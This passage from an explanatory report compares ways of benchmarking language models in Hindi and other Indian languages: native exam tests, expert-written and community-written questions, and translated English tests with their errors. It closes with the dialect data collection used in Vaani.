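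On regional questions, the four strongest commercial models, which the researchers call frontier models, were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate in the original language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight configurations were more accurate in English. The frontier models may recall local facts better in the local language. Translation may also have made some questions harder, since not all of the English versions were checked. A question about a Hindi idiom or verb ending can stop testing the same knowledge when translated into English, and language and linguistics is the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions.

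**Local facts are harder.** In the original languages, frontier models scored 14.5 points lower on average on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones:

| Model | Widely documented facts | Locally held facts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.4% | 62.5% | 16.9 |

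Open-weight models fell by almost the same amount, 14.4 points. When the questions are in English, the drop grows to an average of 20.9 points for the four frontier models, whereas it should shrink if poor command of the language were the main cause. Even allowing for translation errors, this suggests that these models lack many of the local facts.

But part of the drop may come from the labels. GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested, labelled a question as region-embedded when it rated the answer as rarely covered in English-language sources. It might have rated some answers that way because it couldn't answer the question itself. Romanou and colleagues suggest that future work measure availability independently, for instance by counting how often sources in each language mention a fact.

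The models as a group did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions. The share reached 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. India is not among the 18 countries the paper lists as most affected, all with shares of 15% or more.

The paper gives no separate score for Hindi, although its 4,804 Hindi questions are enough for a precise one. Romanou and colleagues plan to release each model's answers, which would let anyone calculate the Hindi score. The overall figures are averages that weight all 91 languages equally, so the drop for Hindi may not be 14.5 points.

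### How scores differ by subject

BhashaBench V1 is the largest Indian test built around professional subjects. Devane and colleagues collected its 74,166 questions from more than 40 types of exam on farming, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Of these, 21,672 are in Hindi and the rest are in English. The table shows the four largest models they tested in 2025, with Hindi scores first and English scores in brackets.

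| Model | Law | Farming | Finance | Ayurveda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% (78.8%) | 65.2% (75.3%) | 49.8% (57.3%) | 54.7% (62.8%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% (80.2%) | 64.1% (74.6%) | 56.3% (63.7%) | 54.8% (60.3%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9% (70.7%) | 60.3% (71.4%) | 64.2% (74.1%) | 48.1% (55.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8% (67.8%) | 45.0% (62.9%) | 57.0% (63.5%) | 37.0% (51.4%) |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the differences between subjects are still useful. Someone choosing from this list would have picked GPT-4o for legal questions in Hindi and gpt-oss-120b for finance, a difference that an average over the four subjects doesn't show.

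The finance result also shows how a subject's name can mislead. The two largest topics in the finance set are problem solving and mathematics, which together have more than 10,000 questions. Devane and colleagues think this is why gpt-oss-120b, which is strong at mathematical reasoning, did so much better than GPT-4o. A bank that wants a model to explain loan terms to customers would learn more from the scores on the relevant topics, if they are available, than from the overall finance score.

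Law is the best subject for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B in BhashaBench, but Verma and colleagues found that open models did relatively badly on law and governance in MILU. The difference is partly due to the models tested, but the questions may also contribute. The BhashaBench law set draws heavily on civil procedure and constitutional law, while MILU's category also includes local governance and government schemes.

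All four models scored lower in Hindi than in English in every subject. The Hindi and English questions are not translations of one another, so the Hindi exams may have been harder. Comparing the models with each other partly avoids this problem. In law, GPT-4o scored 7.8 points lower in Hindi than in English, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 21 points lower on the same two sets of questions. Harder Hindi exams alone cannot easily explain why DeepSeek-V3's gap was so much larger.

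For modern medicine, INCLUDE-2.0 has 13,326 questions on medical sciences across all its languages. Like MILU's health questions, they come from exams, which usually test a professional's knowledge rather than a patient's. In *MedMCQA*, a medical test built from exam questions, a typical item describes a 30-year-old man with chest pain spreading to his left arm and asks for the most likely diagnosis. A patient might ask something an exam is unlikely to include, such as how to change gynaecologists without awkwardness because her current one tells her mother everything. That example comes from the researchers who led Samiksha, the community-built benchmark, and who wrote it for their contributors.

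### Asking experts to write questions

Experts can write open questions that require an explanation, and can say in advance what a good answer contains. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 2,278 questions. They included journalists, linguists, a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies Odishan temples. The process had four stages:

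1. Experts with native-level command of a language drafted difficult questions about their region and speciality.
2. OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models at the time, and kept it only if most of them failed to give an acceptable answer.
3. Experts wrote a marking guide for each question, with points for what an answer should include or avoid, together with an ideal answer and an English translation.
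4. Other experts reviewed the material, and the authors revised it until it was approved.

A language model grades each answer by checking it against each criterion. Suppose the question is why many families in Uttar Pradesh eat khichdi, a dish of rice and lentils, at the festival of Makar Sankranti, and its three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points. An answer that meets the 5-point and 2-point criteria scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. A model's final score is the share of all available points that it earns.

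OpenAI does not report what IndQA cost, but the experts produced fewer than nine questions each on average, along with the guides, translations and reviews, which makes this method hard to scale. IndQA has about 190 questions per language. If they are spread evenly across its ten subject areas, each area has about 19, which is too few for a reliable Hindi score on food or law, for example.

The second stage used GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and removed the questions they could answer. This leaves room to measure progress, but it also distorts comparisons between models. If models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 450 in common, they are equally accurate. But if the benchmark keeps only the 400 questions A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5% (150 of 400).

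IndQA's filter is less extreme, since it kept questions that most of several models failed. But all of those models came from OpenAI, which warns that the filter confounds GPT-5's relative score and could put all its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. OpenAI recommends using IndQA to follow one family of models over time. Even that use needs some caution, because the filter removed questions the older models could answer, so a newer OpenAI model that fails on different questions from its predecessors will appear to improve.

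The filter also lowers the absolute scores. Parameter, a news site, reported at the launch that even GPT-5 scored below 40%. The test had already excluded questions that OpenAI's models found easy, so this score does not mean that GPT-5 would have failed on most questions people ask about Indian culture.

### Asking speakers what they want to know

Experts and examiners decide what a person ought to know, which may differ from what people ask. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who writes to a chatbot in a mix of Hindi and English. She says that her husband sometimes hits her and that she doesn't want to send him to jail, and she asks what she can do to stay safe. The chatbot replies in English with the section of the law under which she can complain. That answer might be correct in a law exam, but it ignores her language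 and her wish to keep her husband out of prison. A more useful answer would mention a confidential helpline, or explain that a protection order is different from a jail sentence.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which involves the public in decisions about AI, built Samiksha with Microsoft Research India and Karya, which offers paid digital work to people on low incomes. Samiksha followed Pariksha, a project with Karya that Microsoft says produced 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models in ten Indian languages. Samiksha also involves communities in writing the questions.

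For the health pilot in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) wrote sample questions on eight health topics after the interviews with five civil society organisations. Karya then recruited and trained five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and asked them to write what they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Coordinators reviewed the questions and asked for revisions where necessary. Each person wrote about 50 questions, for a total of 810.

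Karya paid 10 rupees, about 12 US cents, for each question and 20 rupees for each rating of a model's answer. Writing the questions therefore cost about 8,100 rupees, or less than $100, excluding the interviews, training and review, which probably took most of the effort. The civil society organisations gave their time for free, though the researchers plan to change this as the project grows.

The questions cover a range of topics that would be hard to plan in advance. One Hindi speaker asked why girls now get their periods so early. Another asked how to better organise meals in a household where everyone has different tastes and the elderly need separate food.

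The method also had faults:

- **Examples influenced the writers.** After a sample question about snake bites, several people asked about rat bites. A sample about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy led to one about papaya. The team plans to give broader examples and to check automatically for near-duplicates.
- **Real chatbot questions lacked context.** Workers also translated and adapted 260 questions from chatbot logs into each language. Many made little sense outside the original conversation. In future, workers may use them as starting points for new questions.
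- **The writers were a narrow group.** All 15 were between 19 and 36 years old, and all but one had been educated beyond high school. Older people and those with little schooling may ask different things in different words.

The civil society organisations also disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured a reassuring reply that directed the patient to a nearby clinic, even if it was slightly misleading. Another wanted complete, accurate answers with references. Involving communities reveals such disagreements, but the researchers still have to decide how to score the answers.

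The full benchmark, *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), now exists. Native speakers wrote its more than 23,000 questions in 11 languages, including Hindi and Indian English. After consulting 14 organisations, the team covered health, education, finance and law. They tested 17 models, collected about 150,000 human assessments, and built leaderboards for every language and subject. The benchmark fills several cells that were empty or nearly empty in the audit, particularly open questions in Hindi on health and law. It does not cover farming, which was part of the original plan, though Karya is evaluating models on farming and law in a separate project with Anthropic.

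The benchmark still lacks regional varieties such as Bhojpuri, but finding contributors should not be the main obstacle to adding them. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports a workforce of more than 134,000 people across 28 states. In another project, Sanmati, 20,000 low-income women helped identify gender bias in six languages, including Bhojpuri. They produced over 15,000 sentences, which Karya plans to use in a gender-bias benchmarking tool. A health test in Bhojpuri would need different questions, but it could use the same kind of recruitment and training.

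### Formal Hindi and unequal questions

Exam Hindi is a distinct register, with complete sentences, standard spelling and the learned vocabulary of official Hindi. The Hindi questions in the Samiksha pilot are written differently. The person who asked about family meals spelled *hūṁ* ("am") as *hu* and *kyōṅki* ("because") as *kyukī*, and wrote the English word "manage" in Devanagari. A high score on MILU shows that a model can handle the formal register, but not whether it can handle a message like that one.

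Some exam questions in Hindi may have been translated from English. A board that sets the same paper in both languages may draft the English version first, and a researcher who collects the Hindi paper then gets a translation with no record of the original. Benchmark makers could reduce this problem by recording whether each exam was bilingual and, if the board discloses it, which version came first.

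Using different questions in each language also makes scores hard to compare between languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall on INCLUDE-2.0, scored 92.2% on the Gujarati questions and 37.1% on the Maithili questions. The model may well be weaker in Maithili, but the questions also come from different exams, which vary in subject and difficulty. Gemma 3 12B, a much weaker model overall, scored 47.1% on the same Maithili questions. That is surprising enough that someone should check the answer key before treating 37.1% as a measure of Gemini's Maithili. Romanou and colleagues warn against using their scores to compare knowledge between languages or countries, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about IndQA.

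Questions in one language can also come from several countries. Of the 14,694 Bengali questions in INCLUDE-2.0, only 306 come from India and the rest from Bangladesh, so a developer in Kolkata would want a separate score for the Indian questions. All the Hindi questions come from India, though exams from Rajasthan and Bihar may still test quite different local knowledge.

Native tests are most useful for comparing models within one language. If the same questions also exist in English, researchers can compare a model's Hindi and English scores. To compare Hindi directly with Tamil or Bhojpuri, they need the same questions in all three languages, and at least two of the versions will have to be translations.

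## Translating an English test, and when the result can replace a native one

Translation gives every language the same questions, takes little work, and can cover many languages. For Global MMLU, Singh and colleagues turned one English set of about 14,000 questions into nearly 590,000 items in 42 languages. For the five-part Hindi suite of Kamath and colleagues, five annotators spent ten weeks writing the 848 new prompts, while translation software produced most of the Hindi in two other parts, which total 8,199 items. The largest European case here is EU20, a suite of five English tests that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 languages. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked the suite for errors in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*.

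A translated test can go wrong because of translation errors, which careful work can remove, or because its questions are about American life, which even a perfect translation doesn't change.

### The procedure, with the Hindi suite as an example

1. Choose a source test whose subject matter also concerns the speakers of the new language.
2. Remove or rewrite items that depend on another country's culture, or on features of English.
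3. Translate each question together with its answer options.
4. Have speakers of the language correct the result, with the English original beside it.
5. Recheck the answer key, because a small change of wording can change which answer is right.

Kamath and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Nvidia, followed these steps to different degrees in the five parts of their suite:

| Dataset | What the model has to do | How the team made it |
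|---|---|---|
| IFEval-Hi | Follow instructions that a program can check | New prompts in Hindi |
| MT-Bench-Hi | Answer a question and then a follow-up | New questions for writing, roleplay, humanities and extracting information; translation with human checks for science, maths, reasoning and coding |
| GSM8K-Hi | Solve school maths problems | Machine translation; people checked every problem |
| ChatRAG-Hi | Answer questions about a document | Machine translation with automatic filters; people checked a sample |
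| BFCL-Hi | Choose the right software command for a request | Machine translation of the request only; no human check |

IFEval-Hi uses the design of an English test with new content. The original has 25 types of instruction, such as inserting a word at a given position. IFEval-Hi keeps 22 and omits those that make no sense in Hindi, such as changing between capital and small letters, which Devanagari does not have. Annotators combined each type with an Indian theme. One prompt asks for an opinion on reforming India's education system, written entirely in Hindi and using the letter *śa* at least six times. The scoring rules match the English ones, so the two versions test similar skills even though the prompts differ.

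School maths is a sensible choice for translation because arithmetic is the same everywhere. The main danger is in comparisons such as "10 less than half the age of", where a small translation error can change the calculation. The checkers corrected such errors but left the settings alone. In one problem, Janet sells her ducks' eggs at a farmers' market for two dollars each, and the Hindi version keeps both her name and the dollars. The foreign setting probably has little effect on a model's performance, but a test made of such problems will rarely show whether a model misreads prices in lakhs, the Indian unit of 100,000.

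ChatRAG-Hi is translated from a test that is a poor match for Hindi speakers. One of its questions is whether Japanese train etiquette allows a baby in the first-class car of a bullet train. A model needs to read Hindi to answer this question, but few Hindi speakers would ask it.

The way the team translated ChatRAG-Hi's answers may also have affected its results. They kept a machine-translated answer only if it closely matched the original when translated back into English. Short answers often failed this check, and the team used a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to translate those again. The same model came first on ChatRAG-Hi with a score of 47.5, although on MT-Bench-Hi it came last among the seven large models in the main comparison. The best model on three of the other four datasets, gpt-oss-120b, scored 29.9 on ChatRAG-Hi. The scoring rewards words shared with the reference answer,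 so a model could gain from having written some of the references. These scores don't show whether Llama gained this way or is simply good at the task. Singh and colleagues chose Google Translate over language models for Global MMLU partly because models tend to favour their own output.

The BFCL-Hi team translated the user's requests into Hindi but left the software commands and their descriptions in English. Given a Hindi request to rotate a picture by 20 degrees and flip it, the model must pick commands with names like *rotateImageAction*. This is realistic for a Hindi speaker using existing software, but the team acknowledges that it does not test models on software that is entirely in Hindi.

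**Translating questions and options together.** In many older translated tests, software translated the question and each answer option separately. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) shows how this can give away the answer. One item from WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, says that people worried about wine ruining the bed and the blanket, but that one of the two was not ruined. The model has to say which. In an existing Ukrainian translation, the verb has a neuter ending, which matches the word for "bed" (neuter) but not the word for "blanket" (feminine), so the grammar alone reveals the answer. Yukhymenko and colleagues solved this by printing all the possible endings.

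Gender agreement causes the same problem in Hindi. *Bistar* (bed) is masculine and *razāī* (quilt) is feminine, so a translator rendering "was not ruined" must choose between the masculine *kharāb nahīṁ huā* and the feminine *kharāb nahīṁ huī*, and either form points to one of the options. A translator who sees the whole item can reword it to avoid this.

For Global MMLU, Singh and colleagues paid professionals to correct Google's translations into Hindi, Arabic, French and Spanish. They changed an average of 38.5% of the questions they reviewed, compared with about 10% flagged in GSM8K-Hi. The professionals were asked to improve fluency as well as accuracy, and academic questions contain more specialised vocabulary than school maths, so the higher figure does not mean that Google made four times as many serious errors.

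Better automatic methods can reduce the work. In a method by Yukhymenko and colleagues, a model produces several translations and ranks them over several rounds. The order of the candidates changes each round because models tend to favour certain positions. The model then corrects the top-ranked translation. When the researchers used this and a related method to retranslate four English tests into up to eight European languages, the scores of four mid-sized models rose by an average of 0.9 to 3.4 points, depending on the test.

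Higher scores don't prove that a translation is better, since a leaked answer would raise them too. As more direct evidence, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the new Ukrainian MMLU with the version in Global MMLU and preferred the new one for 8,750 questions and the old one for 2,016. Professional translators can still do better. All four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on a professional Bulgarian translation of WinoGrande than on the automatic one.

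Software can do part of the work of checking a translated answer key. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber found that the position of the right answer matched the English original throughout EU20. But in HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, 327 of 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. A program can easily find empty options, but it takes a reader or a good language model to find options whose meaning has changed.

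The source test also affects how much checking is necessary. Three language models checked the translations, and an error counted only if at least two of them agreed on it. By that measure, 73% of the translated items in ARC, a set of school science questions, had no errors, compared with 19% in HellaSwag. Differences between tests were much larger than differences between languages. Longer texts also tended to get lower quality ratings. A team with money to check only some of its items should therefore start with the long, open-ended ones.

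### What translation errors look like and what they cost

The examples below come from *Recovered in Translation* and two other studies of European languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) checked the tests available for Icelandic, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of errors in EU20.

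| English | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feet and cubic feet | Metres and cubic metres (Slovenian) | The calculation no longer works |
| A shorter distance | A shorter time (Danish) | A question about stopping distance becomes one about stopping time |
| "Wrong", in a moral question | *Faux*, "false" (French) | A moral judgement becomes a factual one |
| Turkey, the country | *Kalkúnn*, the bird (Icelandic) | The right answer becomes absurd |
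| Louis Pasteur | Louis Guðmundsson (Icelandic) | The link to the real scientist is lost |
| "Only I", meaning statement I | "Only me" (Ukrainian) | The option no longer refers to a statement |

The Pasteur error came from an attempt to adapt the test. The translator, a language model, seems to have replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones. This is harmless for an invented character, such as Janet in the duck problem, but not for a historical figure. Instructions to adapt names should therefore exclude real people.

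Many other translations are understandable but unnatural. Yukhymenko and colleagues found a Ukrainian translation of "aquatic organism" that used a word meaning "watery", as in watery soup. A strong model will probably infer what such a phrase means, but its score then partly measures how well it handles bad Ukrainian, which is not what most users want to know.

In the Icelandic audit, three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled samples from 12 tests, marking each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of them found any valid items among 250 from the machine-translated HellaSwag, and fewer than 10% were valid in the machine-translated MMLU. A version of WinoGrande that people had translated and adapted for Iceland had no severely flawed items in the sample.

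Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two translations of ARC that differed greatly in quality. In one, 55% of the sampled items were valid and 7% severely flawed. In the other, 20% were valid and 37% severely flawed, and the published file includes an item that consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The name of the translation model is therefore a poor guide to a test's quality if nobody has checked the output.

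The bird in the table came from Belebele, whose makers say that people translated it without machine translation. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some of the Icelandic translators used machine translation anyway. Anyone relying on the Hindi version should therefore have a Hindi speaker read a sample.

The audit has weaknesses. The researchers knew which tests were machine-translated, and they agreed only moderately on some tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU, which had a sample of 28 questions. They also didn't measure whether the flaws changed any model's rank. Icelandic is a harder case than standard Hindi, which Yukhymenko and colleagues list with German and Spanish among the languages that current models translate well with simple instructions. For Magahi or Garhwali, which have far less text online, the Icelandic results are probably the better guide.

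To estimate how translation errors affect scores, Thellmann and colleagues first needed a way to find errors in large numbers. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages, and the researchers compared these marks with those of several automatic tools. GPT-5.2 came closest, but it found only 44% of the passages the translators had marked.

The researchers then used language models to label errors in a separate set of 651 translated items and collected almost 5,000 answers to these from eight models. They fitted this equation:

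probability of a right answer = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error and 0 if it does not. S is 1 if the English original was faulty, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ converts the total into a probability. The equation compares translations with and without errors while allowing for how hard the question was in English.

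A translation error went with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, depending on which language model had labelled the errors. For questions that the model could answer in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. By GPT-5.2's labels, 63% of the answers were to items with at least one error, and the drop for those was 6.76 points. Across the whole test, that comes to:

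0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

This is a correlation, and texts that are hard to translate may also be harder to answer in ways the equation misses. But random mistakes in the error labels would tend to make the estimate too small. Overall, unchecked machine translation seems to lower a model's score by several points.

Thellmann and colleagues also used the equation to predict each model's score without translation errors. The predicted scores were about 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the order of the eight models hardly changed. They conclude that errors lower scores without usually changing rankings. That may be true, but the analysis could hardly have produced any other result, because the equation has a single β₁ for all eight models, so removing the errors raises all their scores by similar amounts.

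MultiLoKo allows a more direct comparison because it has both human and machine translations of its questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models, and all scored substantially lower with the machine translations. Using machine translations also changed the model rankings more than replacing local questions with translated English ones did. Translation errors may not affect every model equally, which matters most when two models are only a few points apart.

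### American questions in good Hindi

Correcting the translation does not change what a question is about. To measure how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of a particular place, Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the test's 57 subjects and had at least three people judge each of the 2,850 questions. They labelled a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its judges thought that answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English.

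This was true of 792 questions, or 28%. Of those with a single culture label, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 4% South Asian culture. Of those with a single region label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. One subject, Moral Scenarios, explicitly requires judgements by the moral standards of the United States. A high score on these questions in Hindi shows that a model can read Hindi and knows American norms, but not how well it knows Indian ones.

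Deleting the culturally sensitive questions changes the balance of the test. These make up 68% of the humanities questions but only 2–3% of those in science, technology and maths. Deleting them raises the science share of the sample from 33% to 45% and lowers the humanities share from 23% to 10%. To keep the original balance, an evaluator would have to write new humanities questions about India or take them from an existing native test such as MILU.

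Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language, first on all 2,850 questions and then separately on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive ones. Compared with the full ranking, the neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, and the sensitive questions 5.7. Hindi and Chinese were among the languages most affected.

Some of this difference is expected. Neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound to resemble the full one, and the smaller group of sensitive questions gives noisier scores. The two groups also cover different subjects, so a model that is better at history than at physics would move up on the sensitive questions regardless of what it knew about America. Still, the results are a good reason to report the two groups separately for Hindi, as Singh and colleagues recommend. Their smaller version of the test,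 Global MMLU Lite, has 200 questions of each kind per language, all translated or corrected by people.

Their labels show where a translated test contains too much American knowledge. A translated test can also leave out local knowledge, and MultiLoKo shows how much this matters. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested models on local questions written for each language and on translations of the questions written for English speakers. For the best models, the choice between the two could change the score in a language by more than 20 points. It also changed which languages appeared hardest, so a developer who used only the translated questions could spend money improving the wrong language.

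### How well a translated score predicts a native one

A translated test can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. One way to judge this is to compare its rankings with people's preferences. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 30 models, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. It measures agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

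For Chinese, a native test made from Chinese exams had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that tests written for a language match its speakers' judgements better than translations do.

In the same study, however, translated science questions from ARC correlated at 0.82 with the Chinese votes, and a translated set of school maths problems at 0.86, both higher than for the native exams. Subject matter seems to have made at least as much difference as translation. The figures are also imprecise because the study tested only 30 models. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.7. The study included only one native test, in one language.

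Two tests can rank models similarly without measuring the same thing, because a large, recent model tends to beat a small one on almost every test, in any language. Children's reading scores and shoe sizes rise together in a similar way, since both increase with age. The choice of a translated test should therefore depend on its proxy validity, meaning how far its score predicts the native score beyond what a model's general strength already predicts.

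In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues tested whether a translated test can replace a native one in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They paired each of seven native tests with a DeepL translation of MMLU into the same language, and ran 29 models on each pair. The models ranged from fewer than 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 70 billion.

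They first compared rankings using Kendall's τ. This takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

With 29 models there are 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, which change the formula slightly, a τ of 0.89 means the two tests rank roughly 22 pairs in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.51 means they do so for roughly 99.

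The second analysis dealt with general strength. For each pair of tests, the researchers fitted two regressions, equations that predict one number from others:

Model 1: y = a + b₁s + b₂r

Model 2: y = a + b₁s + b₂r + b₃x

Here y is a model's score on the native test, s is the logarithm of its number of parameters, and r is its score on Belebele in that language, a proxy for how well it reads the language. The second equation adds x, the score on translated MMLU. If it predicts native scores clearly better than the first, the translated test contains useful information that size and reading ability do not. ΔR² is the additional share of the variation in native scores that the second equation explains.

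The researchers called a result robust if it met three conditions. The improvement had to be statistically significant. The estimate of b₃ had to stay clearly above zero when they repeatedly drew new random samples from the 29 models. The estimate also had to remain positive and significant when they left out any one of the 17 model families, such as Llama or Qwen. They called a result marginal if it was significant but failed one of the other conditions, and null if it was not significant and its estimate of b₃ was compatible with zero.

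| Native test | Language | τ | Top five models in common | ΔR² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov: university entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 5 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Exam-ET: school exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 5 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE: regional exams | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz: culture, geography and current affairs | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4 | 0.041 | Robust |
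| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 3 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE: regional exams | Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts: people and events | Swedish | 0.51 | 3 | 0.035 | Null |

Translated MMLU worked best for Skolprov, where it accounted for a further 12.8% of the variation in scores. Skolprov and MMLU both test reasoning and medical knowledge, and only 14% of Skolprov's questions depend on local culture. The improvement for Estonian school exams was small because size and reading ability already accounted for 95% of the variation.

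The Danish result shows why the regressions were necessary. Despite apparently strong agreement (τ = 0.82), the translated score added less than 1% once the researchers allowed for model size and reading ability. The result also lost significance when they left out the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models. About 95% of the Danish questions depend on local knowledge.

Local content alone does not explain the pattern, because the Norwegian quiz also has many local questions and its result was robust. Thellmann and colleagues suggest that results depend on how far the native test covers the same kind of knowledge as the translated one. This seems plausible, but with only seven pairs, it is more a description of the results than a tested explanation.

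The researchers also checked whether the translated test only measured familiarity with MMLU's content, by adding each model's English MMLU score to both equations. Six of the seven pairs were then significant, but SwedishFacts still was not (p = 0.092). For most pairs, the score in the local language therefore added information beyond the English score.

The study's limits matter for anyone who wants to apply it to Hindi:

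- All five languages are Nordic or Baltic, and all the translations come from DeepL. Human translations, or another service, might give different results.
- SwedishFacts is the most local test, with 98% of its questions depending on Swedish culture, but it is also the only one where models write an answer instead of choosing one. Either difference could explain the null result.
- A null result does not show that the translated score is useless. The estimate for SwedishFacts was uncertain, and its ΔR² could be anywhere from zero to 0.16.
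- Twenty-nine models are few for a regression. They also vary enormously in size, which makes them easy to rank. A buyer usually chooses among a few strong models, and for three of the seven native tests, only three of the top five were the same as on translated MMLU.

Belebele, the study's measure of reading ability, is also translated from English, so controlling for it may remove some of what translated tests have in common. The study would then underestimate how much translated MMLU adds.

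### A rule for choosing

These results suggest choosing a test by what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which model is better at maths, science or other subjects that schools teach in much the same way everywhere? | A translated test, after speakers have corrected it |
| How much worse is a model in Hindi than in English? | A translated test, with the same items in both languages |
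| Which model knows more about Indian law, history, customs or government schemes? | A native test |
| Which model copes best with questions as Hindi speakers write them? | A native test |

For the first two purposes, the evaluator should leave out culturally sensitive questions or score them separately. Even then, a score on a translated test is better evidence of which of two models is ahead than of how many questions a model would get right in use, because any errors left in the test lower the score. If two models are within a few points of each other, the evaluator should use a native test to decide between them.

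Some purposes don't fit a single row of the table. A health service, for example, needs a model that knows medical facts that are the same everywhere, as well as Indian hospitals and household remedies. It could shortlist models with a translated medical test and then test those on native questions. The Estonian part of INCLUDE had only 224 questions, which may be one reason its result was less certain, so several hundred native questions would be a safer minimum.

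This rule is untested for Hindi, and the strongest evidence for it comes from northern Europe. Translated tests should be more reliable in Hindi than in Icelandic because software translates standard Hindi well. But MMLU was written for Americans, and it may have less in common with an Indian school or civil service exam than with a Swedish university entrance exam.

Researchers could test the rule with existing data. MILU can serve as the native test, MMLU has a corrected Hindi translation, and Belebele has a Hindi version. MILU's subject labels would let researchers check whether scores on the translated tests predict results in engineering better than in local governance. Researchers could also give models the same local questions with and without answer options, which would distinguish between the two explanations for SwedishFacts.

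This check is not yet possible for Bhojpuri or Magahi, because the audited benchmarks contain no native questions in either language to compare the translations with.

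## Testing dialects

Exam papers are rarely available in regional varieties of Hindi, which often have no agreed spelling. Test makers have to decide which dialects to include, who counts as a speaker, how to write the dialects down and where to get the sentences, and each decision affects what the scores mean.

### Dialects, speakers and spelling

Sood, Rajput and Akhtar (2025), in *Speech-to-Speech Machine Translation for Dialectal Variations of Hindi*, give the sentence "I like mango" in standard Hindi and four regional varieties:

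| Variety | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard Hindi | mujhe ām acchā lagtā hai |
| Braj | moi ām acche lagat aiṁ |
| Awadhi | hamkā ām acchā lāgā thay |
| Bhojpuri | hamke ām acchā lāgelā |
| Magahi | hamrā ām acchā laga he |

The words for "mango" and "good" hardly change, but the pronoun and the verb differ in every row.

Sharma and colleagues chose the dialects in INDIC-DIALECT for their geographical spread, social relevance and little presence on the web, rather than by number of speakers, which would have put Bhojpuri first. They also measured each dialect's edit distance from Hindi, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into the other. Measuring this before paying translators is worthwhile because a test in a dialect whose written sentences barely differ from standard Hindi will mostly retest standard Hindi.

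A dialect also varies from place to place. *A study on the impact of region specific data* (2026) therefore keeps Maithili recordings from four districts of Bihar separate. A benchmark translated by one person from one town may produce a "Maithili" score that does not hold in other districts.

Asking people what they speak is an unreliable way to find speakers, since many Bhojpuri speakers call their language Hindi. Vaani, a large collection of Indian speech, gets round this by sampling places instead of language names. Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VAANI*, describe how it works:

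1. The team picked districts to cover as many census languages and regions as possible, 165 so far out of roughly 800.
2. Local coordinators recruited at least 800 people in each district, aged 20 to 70 and balanced by gender. Identity documents had to show that each person was a native of the postcode on record.
3. Participants described pictures aloud, in the language they use with their family. Nobody could contribute more than 15 minutes.
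4. People from the same district transcribed a sample of the recordings, and local reviewers judged whether each speaker sounded like someone from there.

The team also recorded where each person had lived and for how long, so a researcher can separate lifelong residents from people who moved. In the fourth step, a reviewer may mistakenly reject a local minority's speech as foreign to the district.

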